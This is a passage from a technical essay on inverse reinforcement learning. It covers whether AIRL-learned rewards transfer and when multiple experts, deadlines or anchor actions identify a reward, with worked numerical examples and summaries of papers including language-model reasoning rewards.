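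Another possibility is that SAC imitates the expert too quickly to produce a reward that transfers. A policy that soon resembles the expert gives the discriminator few examples of bad behaviour, and Fu and colleagues had already found that training a reward only against recent policies erases what was learned from earlier ones. Such a reward could be accurate near the expert's route and arbitrary elsewhere, which would not harm imitation but would mislead a new agent that starts from scratch. This is a conjecture, but it would explain both the good imitation and the poor transfer.

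It is also unclear which reward the new agents received. The procedure printed in both papers transfers log D − log(1 − D) instead of the state-only part g. If D still contains the old policy, this reward is zero everywhere at the global optimum, so perfect training would leave no reward to transfer. If D contains the new agent's policy, the reward is f plus an entropy bonus, which can work because f stores the shaping terms as a function of the transition.

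### What a transfer score measures

A good transfer score shows that the reward leads to good behaviour in one new environment, but not that the reward is correct up to a constant. The reward could still contain errors that don't affect any choice the agent faces there.

For example, suppose the true reward is 1 per step at a goal and 0 elsewhere, and the learned reward also pays 1.2 per step in a distant room. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts 2 steps from the goal and 12 steps from the room compares these discounted totals:

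- goal: 0.9² × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.1
- room: 0.9¹² × 1.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.4

The agent goes to the goal and gets a perfect score. If an added wall puts the goal 12 steps away too, the goal is worth only 2.8, and the agent goes to the room instead. A researcher who tested only the first layout would have no reason to suspect that the reward is wrong.

The ant test has a similar limitation. In the earlier example of a puck on a line, a reward for position explained the same behaviour as a reward for velocity. A robot pursuing either reward would crawl forwards on its remaining legs, so we could not tell from a high score on the disabled ant which reward the method had learned.

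A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the reward might be wrong or the new agent might have failed to optimise a correct one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the choice of algorithm for the new agent made a large difference even with the same learned reward.

Testing identification itself requires comparing the learned reward with the true one state by state. Fu and colleagues did this in their 16-state problems, after shifting the rewards to the same average. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report this comparison for the robots, so their robot evidence is about how useful the learned rewards are in particular environments.

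### Rewards from language-model reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have adapted AIRL to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The state is the question plus the text so far, and an action is the next step or the next token (a word or part of a word). The demonstrations are worked solutions.

*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps AIRL's basic discriminator and fills in the model's own probability for each step. The expert examples are mainly solutions sampled from the model itself and kept because their final answers are correct. The discriminator learns to tell these from the model's current output. The model also receives a direct reward for correct final answers.

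Training with both the AIRL reward and a direct reward for correct answers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding from 48.9 to 57.5. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 57.0. The direct reward probably contributed to the gain, so the figure doesn't measure the value of the AIRL reward alone.

Jin and colleagues then reuse the reward to choose between candidate solutions, and report that it also works on solutions written by other models. Their score is log D − log(1 − D). If D is computed with the training policy, this score is 0 for every step at AIRL's global optimum, so it is useful only if training stops before that point.

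*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) departs further from AIRL. Its discriminator is an ordinary token classifier that does not use the policy's probabilities, so the recovery theorem does not apply to it. The paper also changes the labels by counting a model's solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's, and by including expert solutions with inserted errors among the negatives. This discourages the classifier from relying on the expert's writing style.

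The experiments tested three models on school mathematics, general science and medical questions. With the best of three reward densities for each case, the learned reward beat direct imitation of the expert's text in seven of nine cases. A single score at the end of each solution usually worked best. Scoring every token was less stable. One model trained this way reached only 38.4 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 85.8 per cent with a final score and 70.1 per cent with direct imitation.

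Fanconi and colleagues also tested the rewards outside their training setting, using rewards trained with two of the models to pick the best of 16 solutions written by the third. In all 18 combinations of reward and question set, this was more accurate than picking at random, by roughly 2 to 13 percentage points. In 12 of these combinations, the reward had been trained on a different set of questions from the one used in the test.

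These results show that at least part of the reward carries over to new questions and to solutions written by other models, but they are a weaker test than the maze and ant experiments. The dynamics of text never change, since writing a token always adds that token to the text. Picking one of 16 existing solutions also optimizes the reward much less than training a new policy on it would, because the other model has already limited the options to plausible ones.

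*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports that Sun and van der Schaar also reused a similar classifier to choose among several answers, though not on tasks that require much reasoning. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) learns its reward from reference answers, without any demonstrations of reasoning.

### Which scores for text can demonstrations determine?

Text has deterministic dynamics, as the recovery theorem requires, but it fails the theorem's decomposability condition, which requires chains of shared predecessors to link all states. Every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts share a predecessor only if they differ in just their last token. No chain links the continuations of one draft to those of another, so restricting the reward to states would not be enough to identify it.

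Demonstrations do determine something useful, though. Without discounting, the general formula for a reward that explains a soft-optimal expert is

r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Summed over a complete solution, the V terms cancel in pairs, with V = 0 at the end:

total reward = log-probability of the whole solution under the expert + V(question).

The last term is the same for every solution to a given question, so demonstrations determine how those solutions rank by total reward. Solutions the expert was more likely to write rank higher. Demonstrations don't determine the reward for an individual step, because V can be any number at each intermediate point.

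Many practical scores are not totals. Jin and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which depends on the arbitrary values of V. Fanconi and colleagues average over tokens, and that average depends on V(question) when solutions differ in length. Suppose one solution has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −2, and another has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −3:

| V(question) | Average reward, 10 tokens | Average reward, 20 tokens | Preferred solution |
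|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.15 | Longer |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.35 | Shorter |

Both rewards explain the expert's behaviour equally well, but they select different solutions. Fanconi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using labels that also depend on whether the model's final answer agrees with the expert's. This gives the classifier information about correctness that the expert's choice frequencies don't contain. The classifier can also detect some errors within a solution. When they changed a single number or operator in a correct solution, the largest drop in one model's token-by-token reward fell within one token of the change 66 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. However, the training negatives also included corrupted solutions, so this test is close to the classifier's training data.

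## What further data or assumptions would identify the reward?

Demonstrations from a soft-optimal expert in a single environment leave one unknown per state, the soft value V(s). If we knew V, we could compute the reward from r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]. We can get more equations for V by observing the expert under other conditions or by assuming part of the reward.

### A second expert with the same reward

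Suppose that in either of two states, A and B, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The expert gains reward d for each step in A and loses c each time it takes a. Its log-odds of choosing a are γd − c, because a reduces its reward by c now and adds d one step later, discounted by γ.

Let the true values be d = 1 and c = 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the log-odds are 0.4, so the expert picks action a 60 per cent of the time. This gives one equation, 0.9d − c = 0.4. It also holds for d = 0 and c = −0.4, which would describe an expert who enjoys action a and doesn't care about A.

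A second expert with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5 picks action a half the time, so 0.5d − c = 0. Subtracting this from the first expert's equation gives 0.4d = 0.4, so d = 1 and c = 0.5.

In general, two experts with the same reward satisfy

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′) | s, a] = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′) | s, a]

for every state and action. The subscripts allow the experts to have different dynamics, different discount factors or both. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if the equations

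w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′) | s, a] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′) | s, a]

have only constant functions w₁ and w₂ as solutions.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run, and prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For each action a, write the block

[ I − γ₁T¹_a , I − γ₂T²_a ],

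where I is the identity matrix and Tⁱ_a is the transition matrix for action a in expert i's environment. Stack the blocks for all the actions. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank can never be 2n, because behaviour never reveals a constant added to every reward. In the example the matrix is 4 by 4 and has rank 3, so the two experts would also identify an unrestricted reward r(s, a).

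Rolland and colleagues show that if the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition reduces to the exact test for a state-only reward under random dynamics. A second expert with a different discount factor therefore identifies an action-dependent reward in exactly the environments where a single expert identifies a state-only reward. Neither method works in the checkerboard, for example.

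The rank condition seems easy to meet where the agent's actions affect everything. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. On a grid of 100 cells, observing two experts was enough to meet the condition when one expert's moves went astray with probability 0.4 and the other's with probability 0.2.

The condition fails if part of the state changes independently of the actions taken, like the rainy days in the earlier example, no matter how many experts we observe. This matters in economics, where such variables are common. In a model of a firm that invests under changing productivity, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, but identification required 799. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features made it identifiable, including the constant, because no weighted sum of those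 features is the same in every state and action.

Some transfers do not require full identification. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward learned from two environments is guaranteed to work in a third exactly when demonstrations from the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind from one of four directions pushes the agent. The reward was not identifiable, but demonstrations from four experts under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for any other wind pattern.

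AIRL can't use a second expert as it stands, because it trains one policy and one shaping function h. If we pooled the demonstrations, the discriminator would compare that policy with a mixture of two experts. Each environment needs its own policy and its own h, with a shared reward g:

f_i(s, a) = g(s, a) + γ_i E_i[ h_i(s′) | s, a ] − h_i(s).

At the global optimum each f_i equals log π_i, so g explains both experts, and the rank condition then makes it correct up to a constant. (This follows from the earlier results but is not a published theorem.)

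### When the environments are almost the same

Even when the rank is high enough to identify the reward, noisy data can make the estimate imprecise. In the A/B example, each expert restricts d and c to a line. If the two lines are nearly parallel, a small error in either one moves their intersection a long way. The table shows this effect for several possible second experts, calculated for 10,000 recorded choices per expert.

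| Second expert | Equation | Angle between the lines | Standard error of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.89 | 0.89d − c = 0.39 | 0.3° | 2.9 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 0.5d − c = 0 | 15° | 0.07 |
| Action a reaches A only half the time | 0.45d − c = −0.05 | 18° | 0.06 |
| Destinations swapped | −0.9d − c = −1.4 | 84° | 0.02 |

All four pairs of experts pass the rank test, but the first pair is useless in practice.

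Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The example has two states, 0 and 1, and the expert gets a reward of 1 in state 1. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But at β = 0.01, the expert picks that action 49.8 per cent of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward picks it 50.2 per cent of the time. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of visits to state 0.

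In the new environment, the agent can choose to leave state 0 but can never leave state 1. (The published definition has a misprint, but this version reproduces the published result.) The expert would leave state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, while an agent trained on the opposite reward leaves with probability 0.04. This second agent loses 4.81 in discounted reward plus entropy.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between environments by principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines to larger spaces. For each environment, they take the space of all reward changes that come from potential shaping and are therefore undetectable there. The first principal angle between two such spaces is always zero, because both contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. The table gives this second angle for the A/B example.

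Call the second angle θ. If each expert's behaviour is within ε of optimal for the learned reward, they prove that the loss under any dynamics is at most

ε / ( C sin²(θ/2) ),

where C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times as large. The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. With γ = 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, two of the factors in 1/C already multiply to more than 10¹⁵. Their experiments do support the general pattern. With experts in north and east winds, the learned reward transferred better as the winds got stronger and the angle grew.

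With a single expert, a reward that fits one environment provably loses little in another if the largest principal angle between the two environments is small. So a small change in the environment may be safe even when the reward is not identified.

### Choosing where to watch

If we can easily change the environment, we can choose the dynamics in which to ask for the next demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) chooses the dynamics expected to add the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It measures information by how strongly the optimal behaviour responds to a change in the reward.

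After an initial round of sampling every environment, the worst loss across the available environments provably falls roughly as 1/n with n demonstrations. In other environments, some error can remain however many demonstrations are collected, because none of the available dynamics reveals the relevant part of the reward.

In one set of tests, the learner could choose among ten environments of widely varying similarity and received 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments:

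| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.126 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 0.200 |
| IRL, one environment | 0.244 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 0.961 |

GAIL's poor score fits the earlier finding that its discriminator retains no reward at the optimum. They did not test AIRL.

From a set of 100 random mazes, the active method often chose ones where walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because an expert that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the other cells.

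### An expert with a deadline

A single expert can also be enough to identify the reward if it has a deadline. At the last step it has no future rewards to consider, so in the A/B example its log-odds of choosing a are −c = −0.5. One step earlier they are 0.9d − c = 0.4. Solving these two equations gives c = 0.5 and d = 1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that do not change over time, assuming the reward for the final state is known. Each possible sequence of actions gives a row of n numbers, the expected discounted visits to each state before the deadline. If every state is possible at the last decision, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when these rows have rank n. Under deterministic dynamics, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest state. The reward in the checkerboard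 example is still not identified, because the starting colour determines the colour at every later step.

The original AIRL can't use this information, because its policy and shaping function don't depend on the time left. To use it, both would have to depend on the time left, while g stayed the same at every step.

### An action whose reward is known

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually identify the reward by assuming that one action in each state, often called the anchor action, has a known reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this action is usually doing nothing, keeping the status quo or taking an outside option, and that its reward is often set to zero.

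Call this action a₀. Kang gives the proof, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Applying the general formula to a₀ and rearranging gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) + γE[ V(s′) | s, a₀ ].

Everything on the right is known except V, and the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. V(s) is the discounted sum of r(s, a₀) − log π(a₀ | s) along the path the agent would follow if it always took a₀. Once V is known, the general formula gives the reward for every other action, including the constant.

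In the A/B example, suppose we know that the reward for b is 1 in A and 0 in B. The expert picks b as often in A as in B, and b leads to B from both, so V(A) − V(B) = 1. The log-odds of 0.4 then equal 0.9 − c, so c = 0.5.

*Deep PQR* (2020) brought anchor actions into IRL with neural networks. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) showed that knowing a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state, along with the weights, is enough to identify the reward. An anchor action is the special case in which one action has all the weight. Another option is to assume that the rewards in each state average zero.

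Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and says it doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. According to *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), the optimal policy is the same whatever value we assume for the anchor. This is true in the environment of the demonstrations, but a false value can lead to the wrong policy in a new one.

Suppose we set the reward of b to zero in both places. The equation for V gives V(A) = V(B), so the expert seems to value action a 0.4 more than b and to have no preference between A and B. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. But if the destinations are swapped, the expert would pick a only 20 per cent of the time, while an agent trained on this reward would still pick it 60 per cent of the time.

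More generally, let e(s) be the assumed reward of a₀ minus its true reward. The error Δ in the soft value satisfies

Δ(s) = e(s) + γE[ Δ(s′) | s, a₀ ],

and the error in the reward of any action is Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′) | s, a]. This has the form of potential shaping, so the demonstrations can't reveal it. If e(s) is the same in every state, the reward error is just that constant. We therefore need to know how the value of the anchor action varies between states, not its absolute level. Setting the value of having no car to zero everywhere, for example, assumes that doing without one is as easy in the countryside as in a city.

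An adversarial method can use an anchor action if its discriminator contains a reward term to constrain, which GAIL's does not. In AIRL, we would let g depend on the action, fix g(s, a₀) at the known value and, if the dynamics are random, use the expected shaping term. econirl describes a published variant, AIRL-Het (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026), that sets the reward of one action and of an end state to zero. According to econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, AIRL-Het can also recover separate rewards for hidden groups of people if the data on each group are rich enough.

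### What if the model of the expert is wrong?

All of these results assume that the expert is soft-optimal and that we know its discount factor and temperature. We can't test these assumptions with demonstrations from one environment, because whatever discount factor we assume, the general formula gives a reward for which any policy that takes every action with positive probability is soft-optimal.

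A second environment may not expose a mistake either. In the A/B example with the destinations swapped, the two equations give c = 0.5 and γd = 0.9, so someone who wrongly assumes γ = 0.5 gets d = 1.8 and fits both environments perfectly. Demonstrations in which each action takes effect one step later would expose the error, because the expert's log-odds of choosing a would be 0.81 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.31, while the model predicts 0.25 × 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.05.

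Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors in the model of the expert are harmless. In maximum causal entropy IRL, a wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), finds that very small errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

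Potential shaping helps explain why. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy of an expert with discount factor γ, for any Φ. For an agent with discount factor γ̂, the same addition equals γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which doesn't affect its optimal policy, plus (γ − γ̂)Φ(s′), which can. Even if the two discount factors differ only slightly, a large enough Φ makes this second term arbitrarily large.

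Villin and colleagues show that if the expert isn't exactly soft-optimal, their guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of soft-optimality. This result looks more reassuring, but the two findings are compatible because when Φ is large, an expert with discount factor γ falls far short of soft-optimality under γ̂, which makes the additional error large too.

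The expert model also affects what the reward means. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. The economists' model of hidden payoffs fits the same data but can support opposite advice. In the earlier choice between actions worth 1 and 0, the person picks the worse-looking one 27 per cent of the time. If those choices are mistakes, an assistant that always picks the first action raises the person's average payoff from 0.73 to 1. If they reflect hidden payoffs, the assistant lowers the average from 1.31 to 1.

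AIRL cannot detect a wrong model of the expert. If f can represent log π_E, the discriminator performs no better than chance at the global optimum, whether or not the assumed temperature and discount factor are right.

### Can we infer the irrationality as well?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that we can't learn both what the expert wants and how it makes decisions from its behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into policies. Many pairs produce the same policy. For example, a soft-optimal planner given reward r produces the same policy as a planner that soft-minimises its reward, given −r, or one that ignores its reward and outputs the observed policy.

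More environments can't rule out the reversed pair, because it makes the same predictions as the original pair in every environment. The rank condition rules out the reversed reward only because it assumes a soft-optimal planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward gives a program for the policy, and a few more lines turn that program into a planner that ignores its reward. A pair with this planner is uninformative about the reward, but it is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the simplest pair. They conclude that we need assumptions about what people value or how they make mistakes, which behaviour alone can't supply.

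A fixed number of bits can still matter. If a pair needs ten more bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it about 1,000 times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and the theorem does not show that the true pair is the simplest.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a 2019 post, *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, that a similar argument would apply to physics. We could divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in many uninformative ways, yet physicists use simplicity to choose among theories. This comparison is a good reason not to assume that the uninformative planner-reward pairs are simpler than the true one. It doesn't help much with the reversed pair, which needs only two extra minus signs.

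Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate a simulated person's planning, including biases such as short-sightedness, and used it to infer rewards. To get around the impossibility result, they either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or assumed that the person was close to optimal. Learning the planner could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias improved it.
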